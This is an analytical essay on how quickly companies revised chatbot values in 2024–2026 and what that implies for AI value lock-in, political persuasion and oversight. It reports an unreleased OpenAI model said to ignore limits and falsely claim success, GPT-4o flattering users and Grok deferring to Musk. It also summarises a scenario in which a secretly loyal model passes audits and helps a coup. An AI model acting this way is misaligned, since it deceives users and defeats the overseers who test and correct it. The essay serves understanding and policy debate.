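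According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said the new model had improved on "model laziness", including a tendency to give up when a task became hard. This improvement may be connected to the model's faults. Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks could also reward it for ignoring a limit that stands in the way, or for claiming to have succeeded when it has not. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if it is true, the training had its intended effect and also caused unintended ones.

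After OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, it promised to treat faults in behavior as reasons to block a release, and the decision is consistent with that promise. But the company was also under outside pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing due that week on rogue AI agents and a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

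OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, Asianet Newsable reports. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If the new model was built on the one OpenAI had withheld, the additional training and testing took about seven weeks. That is far longer than the day OpenAI took to restore an old version of GPT-4o, but much shorter than the six months Google took to bring back Gemini's images of people.

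## Whether quick revision counts against lock-in

Even six months is very short compared with the millions of years that Finnveden and his co-authors consider when they discuss lock-in. The revisions show fairly clearly that nobody had locked in chatbots' values in 2024 and 2025. They are much weaker evidence about a future in which one group controls far more capable systems and wants to keep them as they are.

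### The episodes side by side

In the table, the time to the first fix is counted from when the fault reached users, where xAI, Google or OpenAI has disclosed it. A lasting repair is one that no longer depends on a stopgap.

| Episode | Layer changed | Time to first fix | Time to lasting repair | Who noticed | Who decided | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images, 2024 | Feature switched off, later a new image model | Three weeks | Six months | Users on X, then journalists | Google | Google's aim of showing a range of people, at least at first |
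| Grok on misinformation, February 2025 | System prompt | The weekend users found the line | Unclear | Users reading Grok's reasoning | An employee added the line, according to xAI; the company removed it | The weights, probably |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | System prompt | Hours | Same day | Users on X | Unknown; xAI called the edit unauthorized | The weights, probably |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Software that adds to the system prompt | 16 hours | About four days | Users in Poland, then in the US | Nobody, according to xAI, which blamed a coding error | The weights; the "politically incorrect" line soon returned |
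| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | System prompt | About four days | Unknown; xAI promised to fix the model | Users reading Grok's reasoning | xAI | The tendency in the weights, at first |
| Grok's political slant, May to July 2025 | System prompt | Overnight, for one answer | None; the answers kept shifting | Musk | Musk and xAI | A model that was close to neutral without the prompt |
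| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | System prompt, then older weights | Three days | Over three months, with GPT-5 | OpenAI's testers, then users | OpenAI | Milder flattery in the restored version |
| R1's censorship, 2025 | Weights of a copy | About a month | Under three months, after a fault in a compressed copy | Users | Perplexity | DeepSeek's own chatbot |

In nearly every case, pressure from outside the company forced it to respond, and it chose the quickest fix available, such as turning the feature off, editing the prompt or restoring an older version of the model. No company retrained its own model as a first response. Perplexity did start with training, but it was revising another company's model and was not responding to a public outcry against itself. The lasting fixes took longer or are harder to confirm.

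The companies also had different aims. OpenAI was correcting accidents or side effects, and xAI said it was doing the same in February, in May and on July 8. A company making that kind of correction knows roughly what it wants, because it has an earlier version or a published rule to return to. It can tell it has succeeded when the bad answers stop.

PolitiFact describes programmers working under Musk's direction to remove "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" from Grok's replies. No earlier Grok had the slant he wanted, so xAI had nothing to restore. It kept rewriting the prompt, and about a third of the answers in the New York Times test moved away from that slant. Musk could have Grok changed overnight, a power he did not have over Gemini when he joined the critics who called Google "woke" over its images (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints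 surge*).

Some episodes fit neither description well. Google deliberately made Gemini show a range of people, then found that it had gone too far. Perplexity wanted new behavior, but on many questions it had a clear standard, such as whether the model described the 1989 protests.

A quick revision is evidence against lock-in when a company changes its chatbot's values to suit a new aim, because it shows that the old values were not permanent. If the company is instead reversing a departure from the values it chose, the revision shows that it can protect those values against accidents and disobedient employees. Locking in values for a very long time would require the same ability.

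### The argument from revision

The case against lock-in can be set out in three steps:

1. Companies changed the values of widely used chatbots within days.
2. Values that someone can change within days are not locked in.
3. So the values of present chatbots are no sign of lock-in.

The conclusion is probably true, but few people who worry about lock-in would dispute it. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do everything humans can. The argument counts against that concern only if we also assume that, if AI were going to lock values in, the values of today's systems would already be getting hard to change. The episodes do not support this assumption, because they include no comparison between weaker and stronger systems.

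The second step holds under Ord's definition of lock-in, which depends on whether change is still possible, but it can fail under Finnveden's, which depends on how probable change is.

### Trained values under a new prompt

A critic might dispute that companies changed their chatbots' values at all. Most of the fast fixes changed the system prompt but not the model's weights. When Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions, xAI added instructions against doing so, but the tendency remained in the model. Refusals also returned in the compressed copy of R1 1776, even though the model had been retrained to remove them.

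Grok's answers after the February incident are harder to interpret. The Decoder reported that deleting the line did not fully restore the old answers about Musk and Trump, and that Grok also became more cautious about other subjects, such as climate change and Trump's approach to democracy. The line may therefore have been only part of what had changed. But the answers may have softened later, for ordinary reasons. When Nolan questioned Grok around the time of the reversal, it still answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation", though it did not call him the worst offender.

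The best reply is that people use the whole chatbot, not its weights alone. If a new prompt changes the answers millions of users get, the chatbot's values have changed in the sense that matters to those users. Training can also change the weights, and the laboratory experiments suggest that this takes far less work than building a model.

This reply makes a persuasive case that companies can change a model's values, but it doesn't show that they did so in these episodes, or that they could do so within days without side effects. The first step of the argument should therefore be the more modest claim that companies quickly changed how their chatbots behaved in the cases people complained about, and sometimes left the underlying tendency for later.

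### Faults that draw no attention

The episodes are also a biased sample, because a value that nobody notices never causes an outcry. Suppose a chatbot has 50 slants, five of which are obvious in a screenshot, and the company fixes four of those five within a week. Someone who studied only the public controversies would find that the company quickly fixed 80 percent of the slants, when the real figure was 8 percent.

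The numbers are invented, but some real faults were hard to see. After OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o to remove its obvious flattery, the restored version kept flattering users more mildly for months. Grok 4 searched for Musk's views only intermittently, and users discovered the searches because Grok displayed its reasoning. If it had shown only its answers, users would have had to notice that its opinions resembled Musk's, which would have been much harder to prove.

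A biased sample can show that companies are able to revise a chatbot's values, but not how often they do. A hidden slant is probably no harder to remove than an obvious one once someone has found it, and audits such as Timoneda's can find slants that no screenshot would reveal. However, an audit leads to a revision only if the company agrees that the result is a fault.

Unnoticed values are still far from lock-in. Nobody defends a slant they haven't noticed, so the next round of training may remove it by chance. It could also spread if developers train new models on an old model's answers, as the WildChat experiment suggests. Even then, it would need a great deal of luck to last for centuries.

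### Values that nobody in control wants to change

DeepSeek's chatbot is a harder case for the argument. Perplexity removed most of R1's censorship in about a month, and DeepSeek, which knew its own model better, could presumably have done the same. Instead, DeepSeek made the censorship in Chinese stricter, because the people in control either did not want to remove it or were not free to.

A simple formula separates the ease of a change from its probability. Let q be the chance in any given year that whoever controls a system decides to change its values. If q stays the same from year to year, the chance that the values survive for n years is

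(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 2 percent, values have about a 13 percent chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. A 90 percent chance of surviving a million years would require a q of about one in ten million. The formula does not include the time or effort needed to make a change. Someone who can edit a prompt in five minutes and someone who needs five years to retrain a model have the same q if they are equally unlikely to want a change and the effort would not deter the second person.

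The natural reply is that q has never been anywhere near that low, because owners sell companies, governments fall and people change their minds. Forethought lists four kinds of reasons why past governments failed to last: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technologies that favor new values, and rebellion. Any of these could also put a chatbot under the control of someone who wants to change it.

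This reply is convincing for companies as they are now. No plausible owner of xAI or DeepSeek could keep a chatbot's values in place for a million years, even if they wanted to. Whether that remains true depends on how long the four causes of instability last.

### How advanced AI could make values last

Quick revisions might not count against lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make lock-in feasible, though they discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to bring it about.

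The argument for lock-in begins with how an institution could store its values. With a written constitution, later readers have to guess what its writers would have thought about new problems. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an artificial mind that had learned the founders' wishes in detail, and consult it whenever a difficult question came up.

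Such a mind would be a digital file, and engineers already know how to protect files. Suppose that each of three copies of a bit has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between two checks, and that each check restores whatever the majority of copies show. The majority will be wrong only if at least two copies fail together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03 percent, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001 percent. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to store them far enough apart that a fire in one building would do no lasting harm.

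Next, the institution needs a staff that acts on the stored values. Human officials have their own desires and are replaced each generation, whereas AI systems need not age or die. But developers would have to give the AI systems the goals they intend, and this alignment problem remains unsolved. Forethought argues that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it. The AI systems would not have to be smarter than people or outperform rival systems, which an institution that already dominated the world could forbid.

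The AI staff's values might also drift as they learned about the world. Forethought proposes resetting the AI systems often to a version the institution has thoroughly tested, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and putting important decisions to a vote among many copies with slightly different backgrounds. If some argument or discovery kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

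OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was a primitive version of such a reset, and it shows that a reset preserves whatever faults the trusted version has. The restored version was flattering too, because OpenAI's tests had not measured flattery. Voting would not have helped either, since every copy of that version had the same tendency to flatter. Forethought recommends votes only against random drift, and relies on supervision and testing for other problems.

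Finally, the institution must survive its enemies. With unrivaled economic and military power, it could build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than any opponent and watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a rebellion. It could also spread copies of everything it needed across the planet. According to Forethought, the main remaining limits would be alien civilizations and eventually running out of usable resources.

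Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storage and survival solid and are less sure about alignment and drift. They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating completely. They think there is at least a 20 percent chance that stability over trillions of years is feasible.

They also suggest why people might move toward lock-in without planning it. AGI could speed up politics and technology so much that leaders who wanted to stay safe and in power just for their own lifetimes would have to make society far more stable than it is now. Once they had set up surveillance, international enforcement and constant testing of AI systems, extending that stability might take little extra effort. If society has a small, steady chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will probably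 enter one eventually. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance reaches 63 percent after a thousand years. The ease of changing chatbots' values in 2025 does little to rule out a process like this.

### MacAskill's worry and Hanson's criticism

Value lock-in is a central concern of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that AGI could let people in power keep their values in force indefinitely, because software can survive through exact copies. Those in power could build agents that share their goals, write the goals into an AI directly, or upload their own minds. If one set of values came to dominate the world, perhaps by conquest, no competitor would remain to displace it.

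The economist Robin Hanson disagrees. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he writes that MacAskill treats two different processes as one. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world. In the second, nobody takes over, but competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson thinks immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep changing it, and old programs stop working as everything around them changes. It is also easy to imagine a world where immortals compete and none of them takes over.

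Hanson thinks only one scenario MacAskill mentions could produce a permanent takeover, the one in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts this will happen. He also rejects the idea that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning could not change them.

Recent evidence favors Hanson on this last point, at least for current models. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code also changed its answers to unrelated questions, so its values were evidently not stored separately from its skills. GPT-4o's history also fits his remark about software. OpenAI could have kept the model's weights unchanged forever, but it replaced the model in ChatGPT in less than two years.

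Hanson's comparison with firms and nations is less convincing. Firms and nations change largely because the people in them retire, quarrel and die, whereas Forethought describes an institution that has replaced those people with AI. Such an institution could also tolerate some drift in individual systems, as long as it caught the drift in time. Hanson's doubt that anyone would gain enough power to set up such an institution is more convincing, because Forethought mostly assumes this power and does not show how a group would get it.

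Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedies could cause the outcome MacAskill fears. MacAskill wants humanity to avoid irreversible choices, perhaps for centuries, while people reflect on what a good future would be. He accepts that this would require locking in some institutions, such as limits on how dominant any one country can become. Hanson objects that a power strong enough to restrain nations and regulate competition could also freeze values, possibly much faster than competition would. Forethought takes a position between the two and considers some stability desirable if an institution remains open to a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

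### Easy editing under a lasting controller

Finnveden and his co-authors note that an institution's values could be open to change by certain people's decisions and stable against everything else. This possibility is the strongest objection to the argument from revision, because AI systems can be very easy to edit in a world where values are locked in. Any change in values would then depend on whether the people who do the editing ever want something different.

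Easy editing could even help an institution lock in its values. For an institution with complicated goals, Forethought suggests having a central source interpret those goals and the other AI systems try to follow its interpretation. Those systems would have to adopt each new ruling. Systems that kept the values of their original training would get in the institution's way, and might even resist it.

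Grok 4 briefly behaved a little like one of these subordinate systems. When the news agency AFP asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok looked at polls and then searched X for Musk's opinion, according to SpaceDaily. It found no recent posts by Musk about the election, so it inferred what he would think. It wrote that raising the minimum wage to $30 an hour, as the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani proposed, "could conflict with Elon's vision". A chatbot that always worked this way would change its politics when, and only when, Musk changed his. xAI called the behavior a mistake and told Grok to stop.

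Grok's prompt history is a more ordinary example of how an aim can persist through frequent revisions. The Times tested four versions of the prompt from between mid-May and mid-July 2025, and they produced noticeably different answers. Someone who looked only at those answers would have concluded that Grok's values were very unstable, but Musk's aim of a less "woke" Grok hardly changed in that time. This is nothing like lock-in, since Musk will eventually die, could sell the company and does not control its competitors.

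Musk had full authority over Grok and still couldn't get the politics he wanted. When he pushed it to the right, it moved left on abortion. Nobody could build a lasting institution out of AI systems that are this hard to steer, so the clumsiness of these edits is better evidence against near-term lock-in than their speed is.

The evidence against lock-in has limits. Developers are working hard to control chatbots' behavior precisely, for good reasons such as making them more honest, but anyone who wanted to lock in values could use the same methods. Forethought also warns that if developers keep building more capable AI without ever solving the alignment problem, AI systems with values nobody chose will likely run the world. People might then be unable to revise these systems at all.

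### Three kinds of changeability

"Easy to change" has meant three things so far. A chatbot's values are technically changeable if someone with access to the right layer has the means to alter them. They are changeable in practice if the people with that access are reasonably likely to alter them. They are changeable by outsiders if people outside the company can alter them without persuading anyone inside it.

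Every episode shows that chatbots can technically be changed, though to different depths. Google's pause proves only that it could switch off a feature, though the relaunch suggests that it could also repair one. Grok's February, May and July 8 incidents show that a few lines of text can change a chatbot's behavior and that deleting them can mostly reverse the change. Grok's searches for Musk's views are weaker evidence, because xAI had to suppress a trained tendency and did not show that it could remove it. OpenAI's rollback shows that a company can replace all of a model's weights in a day if it has kept an older set. R1 1776 is the only case here in which retraining clearly changed what a model would discuss.

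The episodes show changeability in practice only under favorable conditions. Google, OpenAI and xAI acted when a fault was embarrassing, easy to demonstrate and contrary to what the company wanted to be known for. xAI acted on Grok's political slant because its owner disliked the answers. DeepSeek did not relax its chatbot's values, although it was technically able to change them. Lock-in under Finnveden's definition requires only that values stop being changeable in practice, even if they remain technically changeable. Most of the evidence from 2024 and 2025 concerns technical changeability.

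It is rarest for outsiders to be able to change a chatbot themselves. Users exposed the line in Grok's system prompt that protected Musk and Trump, but an xAI employee had to delete it. GPT-4o's admirers got OpenAI to restore it for paying customers in August 2025 but lost it again when OpenAI decided to retire it, so some of them now want the weights. Perplexity had the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and could change them without permission, but this affected only its own copy, not the chatbot in DeepSeek's app.

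## Who can change the values, and what limits them

If outsiders can rarely change a company's chatbot, its behavior depends largely on people inside the company. One concern is that a handful of them can change what it tells millions of users, and so influence what those users think or do. Another concern is consent, since users and the public seldom have any say. There is good evidence of control, reach and lack of consent, but much less evidence that a slanted chatbot changes people's opinions for long.

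### How few people a change requires

xAI said a single employee added the line protecting Musk and Trump to Grok's instructions. Retraining a model takes more people, as it did for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Many models seem to get their political leaning from post-training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put questions from a large US election survey to the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight models. The pre-trained versions came out near the political center, mostly because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. All three tuned versions answered much like strong Democrats. The developers may not have intended this, but a company can repeat post-training fairly cheaply, so a few people could probably change the leaning on purpose.

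### How many people met the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025. The flattering update was fully live for about four days, from Friday, April 25, to Monday, April 28. If everyone who used ChatGPT that week did so at least once in those four days, all 500 million could have met it. If each person instead used ChatGPT on only one day, and all days were equally busy, the number would be

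500 million × 4/7 ≈ 290 million

Both figures are based on the assumptions that OpenAI counted people, not accounts, and that everyone used the default model. Some subscribers chose other models, so the real number may be somewhat lower. Many users also would have noticed nothing, because a task like fixing a spreadsheet formula gives a chatbot little opportunity to flatter. OpenAI has not published the share of answers that were flattering.

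The milder version that OpenAI restored stayed the default until August, so it probably reached more people than the version that caused the outcry. The audience has grown since then. Timoneda cites 2026 company figures of over 900 million active users each for OpenAI and Google, though the two companies measure activity differently.

### Grok as a fact-checker on X

Far fewer people use Grok on X, but many of them ask it to check facts. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 22 million, or roughly 100,000 a day. If traffic was average and nearly all of it went to Grok, the faulty code of July 2025 affected around 65,000 replies in the 16 hours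 it was live.

Most of Grok's replies have few readers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views. About 77 percent of users asked Grok only once. A few replies, such as those praising Hitler, reached a much larger audience through screenshots and news stories, but that audience already knew something had gone wrong. A subtly slanted answer mostly affects the person who asked the question.

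Grok is often the only check available to someone who asks it whether a post on X is true. X also has Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections and rate one another's work. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) took a 10 percent sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, so users made about 480,000 in those two months. Only 3.3 percent of the original posts users asked about displayed a community note. Grok named a source or gave a link in 30 percent of its answers, so most users had to trust it or search for themselves.

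Community Notes could limit Grok's influence, because a note appears only when contributors with different rating histories find it helpful. Nobody can reverse those judgments by adding a line to a prompt, although X controls the software that counts the ratings. But the system is slow and may be shrinking. In Bobek's sample, Grok typically replied within three minutes, while the first helpful note took a median of 21 hours. The news site Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared activity on Community Notes with a projection of what would have happened without Grok. Note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after Grok's arrival. Grok may not have caused this, and Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to receive a helpful note.

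Grok's verdicts are usually reasonable. In revised results that Wack and Warren cite, Renault's team compared Grok 3 with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). Matching their agreement rate is a lenient standard, since they disagreed so often. Grok also does worse in fast-moving events, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Still, users have some reason to trust it, and an owner could exploit that trust by slanting a few answers.

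### Whether a slanted chatbot changes opinions

A chatbot instructed to argue for one side can change people's opinions. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Grok 3 moved ratings by 9.1 points relative to a control group, and a version of GPT-4o from late March 2025 moved them by 11.8.

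An August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved only 8.6 points. The researchers believe it was about the same size as the March version, so the difference probably comes from post-training. The March version seems to be the mildly flattering one that OpenAI later restored. If so, an update that users discussed mainly as a change of personality also made the model more persuasive, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

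The models were 27 percent more persuasive when told to offer many facts and pieces of evidence than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These systems are more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters (who had by then practiced against it), so it probably came from how much information the AI could supply. AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, so the effects are not limited to survey answers.

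Most chatbots are not set up to persuade anyone. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether this matters with 1,523 Americans, in conversations about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they chose models that leaned clearly left or right. They used the system prompt to instruct the same model either to argue for a side or only to stay on topic. The instruction to argue moved opinions by more than 10 points compared with the instruction to stay on topic. When the model was only told to stay on topic, the researchers detected no effect, and they could rule out an effect as large as the smallest they had considered meaningful.

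*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, which were not told to persuade. About 44 percent of those who discussed the assigned policies reported that the conversation had changed their views. But the models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed opinions, so which company's model people used made little measurable difference.

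*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports a less reassuring result. Neutral voters' opinions shifted after five exchanges with models that favored Joe Biden, and the shift was correlated with how strongly the answers leaned toward him. This correlation is weaker evidence than Aldahoul's result, which came from comparing the same models with and without an instruction.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most like a secret prompt edit. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to answer as a liberal, a conservative or neither, and 299 Democrats and Republicans consulted it while dividing a city budget among four services. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Participants who recognized the bias were influenced about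 as much as those who did not. The study was small, the model was old and the budget was hypothetical, but the result fits Aldahoul's finding that instructions are what matter.

An owner who wants to change users' opinions would therefore do better to have the chatbot argue for particular policies than to give it a general political slant. xAI's published instructions from July 2025 were general, so their effect on users was probably much smaller than the 9-point change Grok 3 produced when it was used to persuade.

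There is little evidence about lasting effects. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained, which is substantial for a conversation of about nine minutes. But none of these experiments exposed people to slanted answers for months, or tested whether their opinions recovered after the slant was removed. Outside an experiment, people also hear from friends, news media and other chatbots, and they may never ask about the subject the owner cares about.

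An invented example shows how much this last point matters. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot that argues for one side of a policy. In a given month, 5 percent of them discuss the policy with it, their opinions move by 10 points, and 40 percent of the effect lasts. The average lasting change across all users is

0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points

This is very small, but 5 million people have still moved by 4 points each, which could decide a close vote. We can therefore infer little about influence from an audience of hundreds of millions unless we also know how many people ask about the subject.

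### Changes without users' consent

Timoneda concludes that whoever controls a chatbot's political behavior can change it without notice and without any outside check on its political content. Newspaper owners can also change their paper's politics overnight without asking readers, but all readers get the same newspaper, so critics can buy a copy and point to the change. Timoneda notes that a chatbot instead gives each user a private answer, which can depend on what the user has already revealed.

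Keeping chatbot answers private is probably a bigger problem than tailoring them to each user. In Hackenburg's 2025 study, giving models information about a user made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. But privacy can let a slant last longer before anyone notices a pattern.

Most unannounced changes are harmless. Platformer cites the writer Drew Breunig's review of Claude's 17,000-word system prompt, which contained many small corrections. One stated that Trump was president, because Claude's training data ended before the 2024 election was over. Few users would want to be consulted about such a correction. Other changes involve a tradeoff, such as Google's May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved its programming but, according to some early testers, made it worse at other tasks. A company can also change a chatbot's position on abortion without warning users.

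Companies could ask the public before they make such choices. In the Meta Community Forum of 2023, a representative group of 393 Americans discussed how chatbots should behave, including which perspectives and sources they should offer. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the forum and surveyed participants before and after, and Hewitt and colleagues used the results as a standard for judging how chatbots change opinions. OpenAI has also promised to explore "democratic feedback." Such consultation would give users some voice, but the company would still decide whether to follow their advice.

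### Secret loyalties

The worry is much more serious if AI systems act for governments and companies as well as talk to users. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize control of a country. Their argument partly answers Hanson's doubt about whether anyone could gain enough power to lock in their values.

They argue that one of the main obstacles to a coup is that the plotters need many other people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do this work, the plotters would need far less human cooperation.

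A few people at an AI company, perhaps including its leader, could gain control of AI systems by training a model to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve everyone. The model would behave well in tests. If AI systems were by then doing most of the work of building new models, they could pass the same loyalty on to their successors, and few human employees would be left to notice. Governments and armies might adopt the new models because they seemed trustworthy, and the models would then act for the plotters at a time of their choosing.

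The February edit to Grok resembles the first step of this scenario because it favored two powerful people and most users could not tell this from the answers. But the edit was a line of text that anyone with access could read and delete. It changed Grok's answers to one kind of question and gave nobody control over an institution. A secret loyalty would have to be in the weights, survive later training and go unnoticed by people looking for it.

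Current training methods may be too imprecise to instill a secret loyalty without side effects that might reveal it, like those of the insecure-code training. That protection would weaken as developers learned to make more precise changes. If xAI's explanation is correct, Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions also suggest that a model can start deferring to its owner without anyone intending it.

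Ordinary audits would probably miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare situations. If it affected a fraction f of possible conversations, the chance of meeting it at least once in n randomly chosen conversations would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a loyalty affected one conversation in 100,000, an audit of 7,500 conversations, the same number as Timoneda's, would have about a 7 percent chance of including an affected one. The auditors would still have to recognize it. They could improve their chances by testing situations in which disloyalty would bring some advantage, or by inspecting the training data and weights, but that inspection would require the company's cooperation.

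The argument depends on AI systems being much more capable and trusted than they were in 2025, and on the plotters' rivals lacking comparable systems. The Grok edits are weak evidence that anyone could meet these conditions, but they do show that review at a major AI company failed to stop a far simpler change.

### Rivals, users, employees and governments

Competition limits the power of any one company, because a user who distrusts one chatbot can try another. On X, anyone can ask Grok and Perplexity the same question. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, the two agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated. In 13.6 percent of cases, one called a post true and the other false, a contradiction that should at least make a user suspicious.

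Competing chatbots can share the same political slant. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political conversations that people had held with older OpenAI models and had five other companies' models answer the same questions. Three other models judged the answers. All the models gave more liberal than conservative answers, by margins of about 6 to 24 percentage points. Grok had the highest share of conservative answers, at 13 percent, but 20 percent of its answers were liberal. The judges often disagreed, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Switching chatbots would protect users from a sudden edit by one company, but not from a slant that most of the industry shares.

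Users also choose chatbots along party lines. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users leaned Democratic. In their survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from both chatbots changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs, but reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when participants knew Grok had written them. Grok's reputation may therefore protect people who already distrust Musk but do little for those who trust him.

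Publicity about an owner's edits can weaken the owner's influence. Platformer quotes the writer Max Read, who argued after the May incident that Musk's meddling might work against him, because people may believe a chatbot that seems impartial but will be as suspicious of one with a known controller as they are of a newspaper or cable channel. This argument is persuasive for clumsy edits that become news, but publicity offers no protection against a careful edit that nobody discovers.

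Employees can resist changes to a model's values by objecting, leaking information or refusing to help. Retraining a model requires more of them to cooperate than editing a prompt does, and an employee who can edit a prompt alone needs no one's help. Testers' doubts did not stop the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the OpenAI employees who spoke to the New York Times about it mostly helped the public understand the problem afterward. Employees' ability to resist will also weaken if AI systems do more of the work of developing AI.

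Governments have the most power to force a change, and Turkey restricted Grok within days of the July posts. Hewitt and colleagues mention two relevant rules. The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation by AI limits how a system may influence people, while a 2025 US executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government uses the government's power as a customer to favor some values in the models it buys. A government can thus restrain a company or join the few actors who decide a chatbot's values, as DeepSeek's stricter censorship in Chinese suggests.

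### Proposed checks on behavior changes

Better information about changes would make all these limits more effective. The table compares five possible checks and how far companies had adopted them by late 2026.

| Check | What it could expose | What it would miss | In force by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts that match what the model receives | Edits like those to Grok in 2025 | Changes to the weights | Partly; xAI and Anthropic publish prompts, but outsiders cannot confirm a match |
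| Dated rules for a model's behavior | A company breaking or rewriting its own standard | Faults the rules do not cover | Partly; OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules voluntarily |
| Notice of changes | Updates such as GPT-4o's in April 2025 | Effects the company has not noticed | Partly; OpenAI announces retirement dates, but smaller changes can still go unannounced |
| Old versions kept for auditors | When and how a model's values shifted | The cause, if the company withholds its prompts and training data | No for Grok 3 and the disputed versions of GPT-4o; yes in effect for open-weight models |
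| Outside audits | Slants too subtle for a screenshot | Rare or hidden behavior | Researchers run their own, with no guaranteed access |

Publishing prompts takes little effort, but its usefulness depends on whether the published text is complete. A company could let an independent auditor compare the published prompt with the full text that reaches the model. The audit would reveal little that a competitor could use, since the prompt is supposed to be public.

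Written rules are useful mainly because critics can hold a company to them. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy did not prevent the flattering update, but it made the update hard to defend. The rules need to be dated because a company could otherwise change one after an embarrassing answer and present the answer as correct.

Notice can help users protect themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their opinions. As the title indicates, the warning helped. Fisher and colleagues found that recognizing a bias did not help, but their participants received no warning, and the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice the bias. A warning before the conversation may work better than a suspicion that forms during it. A notice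 that says only "improved personality" probably wouldn't help.

Companies already audit themselves to some extent. Timoneda describes an OpenAI evaluation of about 500 prompts, each written with five different political slants, and an Anthropic evaluation that asks for opposing positions on paired prompts. Both use single questions, so they would miss much of what he found in longer conversations. A company also decides which of its results to publish and what to do about them.

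Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps, but they need the old versions or saved output from them. The test by Kröger and Barkett works only if someone collected answers before the change, and Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because he had saved old conversations. A few approved auditors could investigate a suspected change later if the company kept each major version available to them.

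Giving auditors access to an old model would require working software and hardware, and every additional group with access increases the risk of theft. OpenAI also had good reason to stop offering GPT-4o to people it might harm. But auditors need far less computing power than hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI could let them study the model without offering it to the public again. They would also need the system prompts and filters that went with each version.
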